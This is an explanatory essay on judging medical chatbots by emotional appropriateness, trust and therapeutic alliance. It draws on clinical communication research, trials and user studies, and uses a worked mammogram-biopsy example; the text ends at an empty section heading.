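# Emotional appropriateness, patient trust and therapeutic alliance as criteria for medical chatbots

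## What emotional appropriateness, trust and alliance mean in a medical conversation

A medical chatbot is software that converses with patients about symptoms, test results, treatment or mental health. The term covers purpose-built products and general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, when people use them this way. Most current ones run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and generates replies word by word. Researchers first judged these systems by factual accuracy, meaning how closely a reply's medical content agrees with current evidence and guidelines. Accuracy is still the first requirement, but a patient who receives a correct fact also has feelings about it, decides whether to rely on it, and then acts or fails to act. Emotional appropriateness, patient trust and therapeutic alliance are criteria for judging that part of the conversation.

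### One question, three accurate replies

Suppose a woman opens the online report of her routine mammogram one evening and reads that the radiologist recommends a biopsy. The clinic is closed, so she asks a chatbot whether this is cancer.

Only a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a small tissue sample, can show for certain whether a suspicious breast finding is cancer. Results typically take at least a few days, according to the American Cancer Society's *Breast Biopsy*. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Lee, Abraham and colleagues, 2023) provides the best estimate of the odds, based on 2.3 million US screening examinations from 2011 to 2018. Radiologists recommended a biopsy after about 40,000 of them. Cancer was diagnosed within a year in 32% of those cases after 3D mammography and 28% after conventional 2D mammography. These figures include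 ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. They do not support the more comforting figure in an older patient guide, the Department of Health and Human Services' *Having a Breast Biopsy*, which reports that about four in five biopsies are negative.

Her own odds could be far from the average. Radiologists sort suspicious findings into categories under a system called BI-RADS, and the American Cancer Society's *Understanding Your Mammogram Report* puts the chance of cancer at up to 10% in category 4A, 10% to 50% in 4B, and 50% to 95% in 4C.

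Here is a cold reply built from these facts:

> When a biopsy is recommended after a screening mammogram, the probability of cancer is about 30%, though this varies by BI-RADS category. Diagnosis requires a tissue sample, and pathology results typically take at least a few days.

A breezy one:

> Good news! About 7 in 10 of these biopsies turn out not to be cancer. The exact odds depend on the category in your report, and only the biopsy can tell for sure. Results take at least a few days, so there's no point giving it another thought tonight!

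And a steady one:

> Nobody can tell yet whether this is cancer, and it makes sense if that frightens you. Of every 10 women who get this recommendation after a screening mammogram, about 3 turn out to have cancer and 7 do not. Your own odds may be lower or higher, depending on the category in your report, such as 4A or 4C. Only the biopsy can show whether you have cancer, and results usually take at least a few days. When the clinic opens, you can ring to book it and ask who will call you with the result.

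A physician who checked each medical statement against the literature would give all the replies full marks. But the cold reply gives its answer as a positive predictive value, a term few patients know, which means the share of positive findings that prove to be cancer. The breezy reply contains nothing false but could leave a reader believing that the biopsy hardly matters. A marking scheme that gave credit for naming the next step would score the steady reply higher, but it would be measuring more than accuracy.

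Some clinicians would object to the steady reply as well. Sim (2026), in *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI*, describes a patient whose bladder mass had been biopsied by Ashwin Ramaswamy, a urologist at Mount Sinai in New York. Ramaswamy thinks it best to tell such a patient not to think about the mass until the results come back. If the patient had asked a chatbot about it in the meantime, Ramaswamy expected the chatbot to list possibilities from irritation to cancer, leading to "a three-day anxiety fest".

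That is close to the breezy reply, but the patients are in different positions. Ramaswamy's patient had already had the biopsy and could only wait. The woman with the mammogram has yet to book hers, and might not if she is told to forget about it. Ramaswamy was imagining a conversation, so this is a clinician's judgement, not a measured effect. Still, it is a fair warning that a true and kindly worded answer can tell a patient more than they need to hear that night.

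### The criteria and how they come apart

Emotional appropriateness is the fit between a reply's tone, content, timing and amount of support and the patient's emotional state and clinical situation. The same wording can therefore be appropriate in one case and not in another. If the woman's report reads 4C, the steady reply's "7 do not" is false comfort, because it is true of the average patient but probably wrong about her. The cold reply may suit her well if she is a radiologist.

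Patient trust is a patient's willingness to rely on a source of care when its failure could harm them. Letting a chatbot decide whether to have a biopsy takes much more trust than asking it what the word means. Trust is warranted when it rises and falls with the source's reliability. More trust is not always better, because a patient can trust a chatbot more than its reliability justifies.

People's reported trust may also differ from their behavior. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online crowd workers about where they looked for health information. Their ratings of quality and trust varied little between types of source. Of the 63 who had used LLM chatbots, 30 followed the advice and 12 cross-checked it, and both shares were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. Following advice less often suggests caution, but checking it less often suggests a lack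 of caution, and a sample of 63 is too small to establish which interpretation is right.

Therapeutic alliance, a concept from psychotherapy research, means that patient and helper agree on goals and tasks and have a bond. For the woman with the mammogram, the obvious goal is to find out soon whether she has cancer, and the task is to book the biopsy. But she may want something else that evening, such as to get some sleep or work out what to tell her daughter, so a chatbot that goes straight to the odds is guessing at her goal.

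Another of Ramaswamy's patients shows how a patient and surgeon can stop agreeing on goals and tasks. He had large bladder stones and a severely obstructed prostate, and was due for surgery. After an unexpected emergency visit, he researched his condition with AI and came back wanting to discuss prostate artery embolization, a procedure that would have left some of his underlying problems untreated. His questions were reasonable, as Sim reports Ramaswamy saying of many that AI prompts, but he and his surgeon now had different treatments in mind.

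A conversation can meet one of these criteria and fail another:

- The woman finds the steady reply considerate and ignores it, because she does not believe anything a chatbot tells her about cancer. The reply fits and she does not trust it.
- She has asked the same chatbot about her cholesterol for months and it has always been right. Tonight it misreads 4C as 4A, and she believes it. Her trust came from an easier task.
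- She spends half an hour in a soothing exchange, gives it five stars, and goes to bed without having thought about the appointment. The conversation was pleasant, and nobody settled what it was for.

A satisfaction score would not reliably catch any of this, because the five-star rating in the last case is sincere and one for the misread report would be too.

### Feeling, understanding and expressing

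Much of the research on tone uses the word "empathy", which can mean being moved by another person's emotion, working out what someone feels and why, or using words that show recognition of a patient's feelings. This last kind, expressed empathy, does not require the speaker to feel anything.

In people, understanding an emotion, feeling sympathy and responding well often occur separately. A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel very little and still find the right words. A surgeon may be badly shaken by a scan but tell the patient only the measurements. A con artist understands fear precisely but has no sympathy for the person who feels it.

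Of feeling, understanding and expression, only expression can be observed directly in a chatbot's replies. Researchers can test understanding indirectly, for instance by checking whether a reply addresses a fear that the patient only hinted at ("my mother had this too"). Text alone cannot show whether the system feels anything, but most questions about patient care do not depend on this. When raters in a study find a chatbot more empathetic than doctors, they are therefore judging the wording of the replies.

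Expressing empathy without understanding what the patient feels tends to fail. "It makes sense if that frightens you" suits a frightened woman but irritates one who is furious that her test result reached her phone before anyone rang her.

### From scripts and exams to open conversation

Older medical chatbots, and some current ones, are scripted. People write every reply in advance, and rules select one based on the button the patient presses or the keywords in the message. A clinician can therefore read every possible reply before release, but a message the writers did not foresee gets a stock or irrelevant answer.

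A generative chatbot uses an LLM to write each reply from scratch, one word or word fragment at a time, as a likely continuation of the conversation so far. It can respond to the mother's cancer, the closed clinic and the daughter without anyone having planned for them. But no clinician reads the reply before the patient does. Small changes in how she phrases the question can change the tone of the answer, and the same system might produce the cold reply one day and the breezy one the next.

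Many of the earlier mental health trials tested scripted chatbots, which use a fixed set of texts. Their results do not automatically apply to generative chatbots. A trial of a generative chatbot tests how one version of a model tends to respond, and the developer may replace that version within months.

Researchers first assessed LLMs in medicine with multiple-choice questions from licensing exams, scored by the share of correct answers. These questions supply the relevant facts, have one right option, and don't require the model to respond to a frightened patient. Physicians then rated free-text answers to patients' questions, at first mainly for correctness and safety.

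Automatic scoring was cruder. In *Foundation Metrics*, Abbasian, Khatibi and colleagues (2023) reviewed the measures then in use, including BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases a reply shares with a reference answer. They tried both on two sentences that each recommend exercise and a balanced diet for the heart. The sentences meant the same thing but scored only 0.39 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. A wrong answer could score higher if it shared more words with the reference. Existing measures also neglected trust-building, empathy and emotional support, and the team proposed scoring healthcare chatbots separately on accuracy, trustworthiness, empathy and technical performance.

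Developers have since taken some steps in that direction. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes test scenarios and marking schemes, written with hundreds of physicians, that cover communication and awareness of context as well as accuracy and safety.

### How many people ask

Many people use chatbots for health, as the woman in the example does. Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, found in June 2026 that 51% of American adults use AI chatbots for any purpose. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports from the same survey that 34% use them for health. A quarter of all adults use them to find the cause of symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 20% to understand lab results. Eighteen percent say one reason is that they are uncomfortable talking about the subject.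 Health use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over. It is 32% among people aged 50 to 64, the age group that includes the median age at a screening mammogram in the US data.

Regular use is somewhat lower. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of US adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. In a survey by the polling firm YouGov, 8% of Americans turned to AI first for health guidance, compared with 24% who turned first to search engines and 22% to health professionals. In an earlier KFF poll, one in five people who used AI for health said they did so partly because they had trouble getting or affording care.

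OpenAI says more than 300 million people worldwide bring health questions to ChatGPT each week. In January 2026, it gave the figure as 230 million in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*.

Kikuchi and colleagues report that 47% of those who use chatbots for health find the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% somewhat helpful. These figures measure satisfaction, which may not show that a reply was emotionally appropriate, since the women who received the breezy reply might well have been satisfied with it.

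### Correlations, trials and effect sizes

Testing whether a way of replying helps patients requires other methods. A correlation measures how closely two things vary together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no consistent pattern) to +1 (they always rise together). Yun and Bickmore found a correlation of 0.31 between favourable attitudes to AI in medicine and use of chatbots for health. The link is modest, and its direction is unclear. Liking AI may lead people to use it, or good experiences with it may lead them to like it. The same problem applies to any finding that patients who rate a chatbot as warm also feel better, since people who already feel better may give kinder ratings.

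A randomised trial deals with this by assigning the replies at random. Suppose researchers toss a coin to decide whether each of 400 women with a biopsy recommendation receives the cold reply or the steady one. The two groups should then be similar in age, temperament and risk, apart from chance differences, so the reply probably caused any clear difference between them afterwards. The findings still depend heavily on what the researchers measure, since a trial of the breezy reply might show less anxiety that night but more missed biopsies a month later.

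Trials also use different questionnaires, so researchers convert their results into a common unit. The standardised mean difference is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

standardised mean difference = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

In an invented trial, women who get the cold reply average 50 on an anxiety scale from 20 to 80, women who get the steady reply average 46, and the standard deviation is 10. Dividing the 4-point difference by the standard deviation gives 0.4. In a second invented trial, which uses a scale from 0 to 21, the difference is 1.6 points and the standard deviation is 4, which also gives 0.4. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.4, if scores follow a bell curve, a woman picked at random from the steady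 group would be calmer than one picked at random from the cold group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

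## How communication affects patients' health

Communication sometimes helps a patient directly. A man who hears that his scan is normal is immediately less anxious and probably sleeps better that night. More often the benefit comes later, through something the patient does, such as booking a biopsy, taking tablets or mentioning a symptom that changes the diagnosis.

*Pathways from Communication to Health Outcomes*, a chapter in a 2007 US National Cancer Institute monograph, sets out a model of these indirect routes. During the consultation, communication affects things such as how much the patient understands and whether she trusts the clinician. These affect what happens in the following weeks, including whether she gets the care she needs and keeps to her treatment, which in turn affects her survival and quality of life. The chapter's example is a woman with breast cancer who is reluctant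 to take the drug tamoxifen. If she feels able to ask questions, the clinician is more likely to explain the benefits and risks in a way she understands. The explanation increases her trust and her willingness to take the drug, and taking it may lengthen her life.

The model has at least seven such routes. Good communication can improve patients' access to care, their knowledge, the therapeutic alliance, how they handle their emotions, support from family and others, the quality of medical decisions, and patients' confidence that they can look after themselves.

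This gives a chatbot several chances to help or fail the woman with the mammogram. She takes blood thinners, which the clinic needs to know before a biopsy, but she might not mention them unless something prompts her. She also has to understand that the biopsy will give a definite answer, remember this when the clinic opens, and then call. She may feel better or worse regardless of what she does about the appointment.

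Researchers have tested few of these routes in full, and the chapter calls much of its account speculative. In one trial it describes, Oliver and colleagues coached cancer patients to ask questions about managing their pain. The coached patients later reported less pain than the control group, but they knew no more and followed their treatment no more closely. They may have told their doctors more, allowing a better pain plan, or gained the confidence to use what they already knew. The trial's measurements could not distinguish between these explanations.

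*Communication skills training for physicians improves health literacy and medical outcomes* reports a randomised trial with doctors who treated high blood pressure. The training affected blood pressure mostly indirectly, through patients' confidence, their ability to use health information, and how closely they followed treatment.

### What trials with human clinicians have found

Most of the evidence on these routes comes from human clinicians. The most informative studies are trials that change how clinicians behave and then measure their patients' health. *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes* (Kelley, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2014) pooled 13 such trials from general medicine. It excluded mental health care, where a stronger alliance is known to go with better outcomes. It also excluded trials that measured only satisfaction or adherence, and trials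 in which one group had longer consultations, so extra time cannot explain the result.

The combined effect was a standardised mean difference of 0.11, so a patient picked at random from the better-communication group would do better than one from the comparison group about 53% of the time. Effects in individual trials ranged from −0.23, where the comparison group did better, to 0.66.

Even this small figure may not be due to the relationship alone. In eight of the trials, the improved care also included things such as leaflets, coaching for patients or monthly performance reports for doctors. In two others, researchers told the clinicians in the comparison group to be less empathic or more controlling than they might otherwise have been, which would exaggerate the benefit over ordinary care. However, most of the trials were not designed to test the relationship, and Kelley and colleagues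 suggest that some may have given patients and clinicians too little contact for it to matter.

They also point out that many respected treatments have small effects on this scale. Aspirin's effect on heart attacks over five years, for example, is only 0.06. But this comparison makes communication look better than it should. Heart attacks are uncommon, so a drug can prevent a good share of them and barely change the standardised difference. Avoiding a heart attack also matters far more than a slightly lower pain score.

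*Effects of empathic and positive communication in healthcare consultations* (Howick, Moscrop, Mebius and colleagues, 2018) examined the two kinds of communication separately. In seven trials, more empathic consultations improved pain, anxiety and satisfaction by 0.18 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, was 0.03 to 0.32, so the benefit could be close to zero. According to *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations*, a later analysis of the same trials, three concerned chronic pain, and the others dealt with anxiety, distress in cancer patients, irritable bowel syndrome and satisfaction after a primary care visit. A search in November 2018 found no further trials.

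Twenty-two of the review's 28 trials tested positive expectations, in which the clinician encourages the patient to expect a benefit. The effect was larger on psychological outcomes, mostly pain (0.43), than on physical outcomes, such as airway function or length of hospital stay (0.18). The physical result is some of the better evidence that a clinician's words can affect more than how patients say they feel, though the trials varied a good deal and blinding was difficult. Howick and colleagues found no sign of harm in the 11 trials that looked for it.

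None of this justifies the breezy reply to the woman with the mammogram, because telling a patient that her painkillers should work is different from cheering her up before anyone has made a diagnosis.

### Whether patients follow treatment

Better communication ought to have the most room to help with adherence. About half of patients with chronic conditions do not take their long-term treatment as prescribed, according to research cited in *Examining the relationship between healthcare practitioners' communication and patient adherence to treatment* (Keshtkar, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026).

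The best-known estimate of how doctors' communication affects adherence comes from *Physician communication and patient adherence to treatment* (Haskard Zolnierek and DiMatteo, 2009), which combined 106 correlational studies and 21 experiments in which doctors received communication training. In the correlational studies, patients whose doctors communicated poorly had a 19% higher risk of not following treatment. For instance, 50 in every 100 patients would not follow it, instead of 42. In the experiments, the odds of adherence were 1.62 times as high when the doctor had been trained. If half the patients of untrained doctors follow their treatment, about 62% of trained doctors' patients would.

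Other results are weaker. *The effect of physician-patient collaboration on patient adherence in non-psychiatric medicine* (2009) found that collaboration between doctors and patients had an average effect of only 0.145 on adherence across 48 studies. For high blood pressure, *The impact of doctor–patient communication on medication adherence and blood pressure control* describes several trials in which training or counselling improved adherence and several in which it made no significant difference.

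Keshtkar and colleagues reviewed studies published since 2014. In all 18 observational studies, better communication was associated with better adherence. The six randomised trials, with 733 patients in total, had a pooled effect of 0.42. This is larger than most of the effects above, but the confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.93, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

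Trials that rely on patients' own reports of adherence may overstate the benefit of good communication, because patients who have just had several friendly conversations about taking their tablets have an obvious reason to say they take them. In a Turkish trial with 80 cancer patients, a nurse used motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a patient's own reasons for change. Patients rated their own adherence, and the groups differed by about 1.8 standard deviations, which is implausibly large for most treatments. A French trial with 377 diabetic patients used pharmacy refill records instead, and the difference was about 0.2 standard deviations. In an American trial with 44 cancer patients, which used medical charts, the comparison group did slightly better. These trials differed in other ways too, so the way of measuring adherence may not explain the whole gap.

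### What patients report and what tests measure

The same problem runs through research on trust. Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues (2017), in *Trust in the health care professional and health outcome*, pooled 47 observational studies with 34,817 participants. Overall, patients who trusted their clinician more had better outcomes, with a correlation of 0.24. That average combines very different results:

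| Outcome | Studies | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| Patient satisfaction | 15 | 0.57 |
| Health-related quality of life | 5 | 0.18 |
| Health behaviour, as patients report it | 21 | 0.14 |
| Symptoms, as patients report them | 13 | 0.13 |
| Ratings by a professional | 2 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Objective measures, such as blood pressure | 15 | −0.02 (not significant) |

Trust and satisfaction are both opinions about the same clinician, so it is unsurprising that they correlate. Trust has no relationship with objective measures of health. It could still improve physical health, because a real benefit could be hidden if, for example, the sickest patients see their doctors most often and come to trust them most. The overall correlation doesn't show that trust makes anyone healthier, though. Only four of the studies stated that they measured trust before the outcome, so in the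 others patients may have felt better before they came to trust their clinician.

More satisfied patients can have worse health outcomes. *Pathways from Communication to Health Outcomes* cites a study in which diabetic patients who were more satisfied with their care controlled their weight less well. Asking questions and pressing a point can also cause friction, which leaves a patient less satisfied but better informed. Developers who tune a chatbot's replies on user ratings may therefore favor replies that please patients but don't inform them or improve their health.

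### When the chatbot knows and the user does not find out

In a clinic, what a doctor knows is hard to separate from what the doctor communicates. With a chatbot, researchers can give the model the whole case, record its answer, and then see what an ordinary person learns from using the same model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

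Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill in everyday life, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering.

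Participants imagined having the symptoms in up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had in mind. The marking was generous, because naming any one condition on the doctors' list counted as correct.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups and collected 600 responses from each. Three groups used chatbots, one each built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searched the internet before replying. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

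Given the full text of the scenarios, the models nearly always named a relevant condition, though they were much less good at choosing the level of care. In conversation with participants, the same models mentioned a relevant condition less often:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario |
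|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants' own final answers were even worse. With any of the three chatbots, fewer than 34.5% of participants named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the right level of care. The control group did no worse at choosing the level of care, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. All groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

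The models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time and mentioned one to the user about 69% of the time, but users named one at most about a third of the time. More than half of this drop occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition to the user.

To see how this happened, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those users supplied more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. A doctor taking a history would have asked for the missing details, since patients often cannot tell which symptoms matter. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers.

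The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a user in Britain part of an American phone number and Australia's emergency number. Twice, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail.

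Users then had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were correct, only slightly more than among the suggestions. At least two users seem to have judged the advice by its manner. One explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident", but a confident manner can also lead people to trust wrong advice. Another user held back information to test the model, and a few noticed errors and steered the conversation away from them.

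Standard tests would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o, who named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. Across scenarios, the simulated patients' scores were unrelated to the human participants' scores on naming conditions, and only weakly related on choosing the level of care.

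The experiment ran from August to October 2024 on three models that are now several generations old, and it does not appear to have been repeated with current ones. Newer models would probably do better on the scenarios alone, but the older ones already scored about 95% at naming conditions, which left little room for improvement. The open question is whether newer models are better at asking for what the user left out and at making the important suggestion stand out. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether progress on medical tests would help real users or merely widen the gap between test scores and results in practice.

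The participants were healthy enough to do an online task for £2.25, and they described symptoms they had read about. Someone with the worst headache of her life might describe it more vividly, or might be too frightened to type much.

### Is it all just information?

A sceptic could accept all the results so far and argue that communication matters mainly because it carries information. On this view, a doctor's warmth is a courtesy, and chatbot developers should focus on clear questions and answers rather than feelings.

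*Interventions to Improve Communication at Hospital Discharge and Rates of Readmission* pooled 15 trials of better communication with patients going home from hospital. Patients who received it were 24% more likely to be following their treatment a month later. However, nine of the trials had a high risk of bias, and there were signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

Evidence that warmth alone works is much harder to find. *Healing in a Social Context* summarises a 2001 review by Di Blasi and colleagues, who found 25 trials of how the setting and manner of care affect health. Nineteen tested what the review called cognitive care, mostly giving information or shaping patients' beliefs about treatment. None tested emotional care alone. Four combined the two, and patients did better when practitioners were warm and informative than when they were neutral. But the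 warm practitioners also told patients that they would soon be better, so it is impossible to tell whether the warmth or the reassuring prediction helped.

Later trials have not really solved this problem. Communication training commonly teaches doctors to ask open questions, stop interrupting and respond to fears. Kelley and colleagues observe that these habits improve the exchange of information and the relationship at the same time. For example, a doctor who does not interrupt seems kinder and also hears about symptoms the patient might not otherwise have mentioned.

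The pain results are harder for the sceptic to explain. Oliver's coached patients had less pain without knowing more. Positive expectations also reduced pain. A hopeful message does convey information, but it seems to work partly by changing how the patient feels, not only by telling her what to do. The seven empathy trials showed a smaller effect in the same direction. These benefits matter to people in pain, but there is no comparable evidence that warmth alone lowers blood pressure or lengthens lives.

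The chatbot experiment partly supports the sceptic, because the failures were mainly in passing information from user to chatbot or from chatbot to user. But the objection does not justify judging a medical chatbot by its accuracy alone, since the models had the information and most users still left without it. Getting the facts across is part of communication, and it depends on what the user is willing to say and prepared to believe.

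Tone could plausibly affect both what patients disclose and whether they follow advice. A man who is embarrassed about blood in his stool may mention it only to a listener who has put him at ease, and a woman who feels dismissed may ignore a correct suggestion. Bean and colleagues did not vary the tone of the replies, and their participants described symptoms that were not their own, so they had no reason to be embarrassed.

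## Fitting a reply to the patient's emotional state

To fit a reply to a patient's emotional state, a clinician or chatbot has to notice a sign of emotion, judge what the patient needs, choose a response, decide how much to say and when, and check whether it helped. A reply that misjudges the need will fail even if it is kindly worded.

### From the first cue to the check

Clinicians often look first to a patient's face for signs of emotion. *Facilitators Associated With Building and Sustaining Therapeutic Alliance in Advanced Pediatric Cancer* quotes an oncologist saying, "You just got the most nervous look on your face." A text-based chatbot has only the patient's words, and patients seldom write down what they feel. Shetty, Gregor and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages*, examined 1,100 messages from patients to primary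 care doctors in Pennsylvania. Just over half contained an opening for empathy. Of those, 94% described a difficulty, such as a symptom or a problem getting care, while only 17% expressed an emotion, sometimes just through capital letters or an "ugh". The researchers also planned to rate each cue's strength, but found this too hard to judge from text.

An emotional cue rarely makes clear what the patient needs, and the surest way to find out is to ask. A woman halfway through chemotherapy who writes "I can't do this any more" may want comfort, information about side effects, or help deciding whether to stop. She may also be thinking of suicide and need urgent help.

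When a doctor expresses empathy, the timing can matter as much as the wording. For *Characteristics of Physician Empathetic Statements During Pediatric Intensive Care Conferences*, October, Dizon and colleagues (2018) recorded 68 meetings between doctors and the families of critically ill children. The doctors made 364 empathic statements and buried 38% of them, usually by going straight on with medical talk. When they paused instead, families opened up 71% of the time, for example by sharing a fear, thanking the doctor or crying, compared with 12% after a buried statement.

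Part of that gap comes from the definitions, because a statement also counted as buried if a second doctor spoke next or the first asked a closed question, which left the family little room to answer. But even among the statements that families answered, the shares were 74% and 20%. Nobody told the doctors when to pause, so they may have paused more often with families who already seemed ready to talk.

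A chatbot can't pause as a doctor can, so it has to end its message to give the patient a chance to respond. If it follows one sentence of sympathy with six paragraphs about biopsies, it buries the sympathy, as those doctors did. It also can't see from the patient's face that a sentence has gone wrong, so it has to check by asking, for instance, what she makes of the news or what she plans to do next.

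### SPIKES and NURSE

Doctors have methods for doing this under pressure. The best known for bad news is a six-step protocol that Baile, Buckman and colleagues (2000) set out in *SPIKES*:

| Step | What the clinician does |
|---|---|
| Setting | Finds somewhere private, sits down, and lets the patient choose who else is there |
| Perception | Asks what the patient already understands |
| Invitation | Asks how much the patient wants to know |
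| Knowledge | Warns that bad news is coming, then gives it in plain words and small pieces |
| Emotions | Responds to the patient's reaction before moving on |
| Strategy and summary | Works out a plan with the patient |

The rule for the perception and invitation steps is "before you tell, ask". In the emotions step, the doctor observes the patient's emotion, identifies it, finds the reason for it, and then says something that connects the emotion to that reason. In the paper's example, a patient cries at the news that her tumour has grown, and the doctor pauses and tells her he wishes the news were better. In a survey at a 1998 cancer conference, 52% of the doctors who responded expected this step to be the hardest.

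The original SPIKES paper reported that doctors and students who learned the protocol felt more confident, which is weaker evidence than a measured benefit to patients would be. McCollom and Tsang (2026), in *Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES*, cite later evidence that training improves clinicians' measured performance. They also note that patients now sometimes read difficult results online before they see their oncologist. The woman with the mammogram likewise got her result with nobody there to ask what she understood or wanted to know, so a chatbot has to ask her afterwards.

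NURSE covers the emotional part in more detail. Its letters stand for five kinds of statement: naming the emotion, expressing understanding, showing respect for what the patient has done, offering support, and exploring what lies behind the feeling. VitalTalk's *NURSE statements for articulating empathy*, a guide from an organisation that trains clinicians, advises them to describe an emotion as slightly milder than it appears and not to suggest that they understand everything.

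That warning applies even more to a chatbot. Support is also awkward for a chatbot because the guide's example is a promise: "I will do my best to make sure you have what you need." A doctor can keep that promise by calling someone for the patient, but most chatbots can only tell the patient whom to contact.

Using NURSE can also distract from answering a good question. In one exercise from the Washington Medical Commission's *Responding to Emotion Communication Drills*, a frustrated relative asks why her mother needs two pills for the same thing. The suggested reply acknowledges how careful she is being with her mother's medicines. This is a good start, but if a chatbot stopped there, she still would not know whether one of the pills was a mistake.

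### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the woman with the mammogram writes, "It says biopsy recommended. My mother had this too." Her mention of her mother is an emotional cue, even though she hasn't named a feeling. A chatbot using these methods might answer, "That sounds like a worrying thing to read, especially after what happened to your mother. Shall we go through what the report means, or is something else on your mind?" The reply names the emotion mildly, asks what she wants to discuss, and adds nothing else.

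She writes back, "Just tell me if it's cancer." She has now asked for information, and more sympathy would only delay it. The chatbot tells her that only the biopsy can show whether it is, gives her the average odds, offers to look at the category in her report with her, and ends the message.

She ignores the offer and says she keeps thinking about her daughter. Continuing to discuss categories would miss this second cue, so the chatbot asks what worries her most. She doesn't know whether to tell her daughter yet, and after some discussion she decides to wait until she has a date for the biopsy. The chatbot then asks what she will do when the clinic opens. She says she will ring to book, and remembers that she should mention her blood thinners. If she had said there was no point in ringing, that would have suggested the earlier replies had not worked.

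### Missed cues and unwanted sympathy

Clinicians often miss emotional cues themselves. October and colleagues counted 125 times when a family expressed emotion and the doctor did not respond with empathy. Most often the doctor gave medical information instead. One relative said that going home with a chest tube scared her, and the doctor explained at length why the tube was necessary. In the Pennsylvania messages, clinicians expressed empathy in only 64 of the 483 replies to patients who had given them an opening to do so.

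Putting reassurance before facts is another human habit that long predates chatbots. *Actual and Missed Opportunities for End-of-Life Care Discussions With Oncology Patients* reports that when people with stage IV cancer raised worries about dying or their disease getting worse, their oncologists often responded with optimism about the outlook. An optimistic answer can end the discussion just when the patient has found the courage to raise the subject.

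Chatbots can also offer sympathy that patients don't want. Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* with 191 US adults caring for children. Experts at a Los Angeles children's hospital vetted 40 questions about common childhood infections, and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered each in a brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic style. Each caregiver read three questions with two answers apiece and rated every answer on eight qualities and overall satisfaction, which produced 1,146 sets of ratings.

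Before seeing any answers, nearly half the caregivers rated empathy as having low or very low importance, the worst result among the eight qualities. Yet they were more satisfied with answers they found more empathetic. With the other ratings held constant, each extra point for empathy on a five-point scale was associated with 1.48 times the odds of a higher satisfaction rating. The odds ratio was 2.53 for usefulness and 1.81 for perceived accuracy, while covering more topics made no detectable difference. Each caregiver gave all the ratings for an answer in one sitting, so a good overall impression may have raised several of them together.

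Caregivers disagreed about empathy more than about any other quality. They called an answer cold in 77 of 415 critical comments and too empathetic in 37. Some found warmth reassuring when a symptom was alarming. Others wanted less of it in an emergency, including one who objected to an AI "sounding more like a friend at a kitchen table". Eighteen people rejected any empathy from a chatbot, saying it wasted time, seemed fake or patronising, or made them doubt the medical content.

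Reactions to disclaimers seemed to depend more on the stakes. When an answer dealt with doses or possibly serious symptoms, caregivers often thought the chatbot was responsible to add that it was not a doctor. After a basic fact, some found the same sentence patronising or took it as a sign that the chatbot had little to offer. One caregiver said that routine disclaimers reduced confidence in the advice. The link to stakes is plausible, but it rests on only 23 comments in favour of disclaimers and 18 against. Huang and colleagues did not vary the disclaimers in a controlled way or analyse urgent questions separately.

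In their comments, caregivers also complained about length (120 comments) about as often as lack of detail (116). Those who wanted detail often asked for something specific, such as a source, a reason, or the point at which to see a doctor. Warmth does not make up for vague advice, which one of them said could keep a parent at home with a child who should already be in the emergency room.

### Advice before questions

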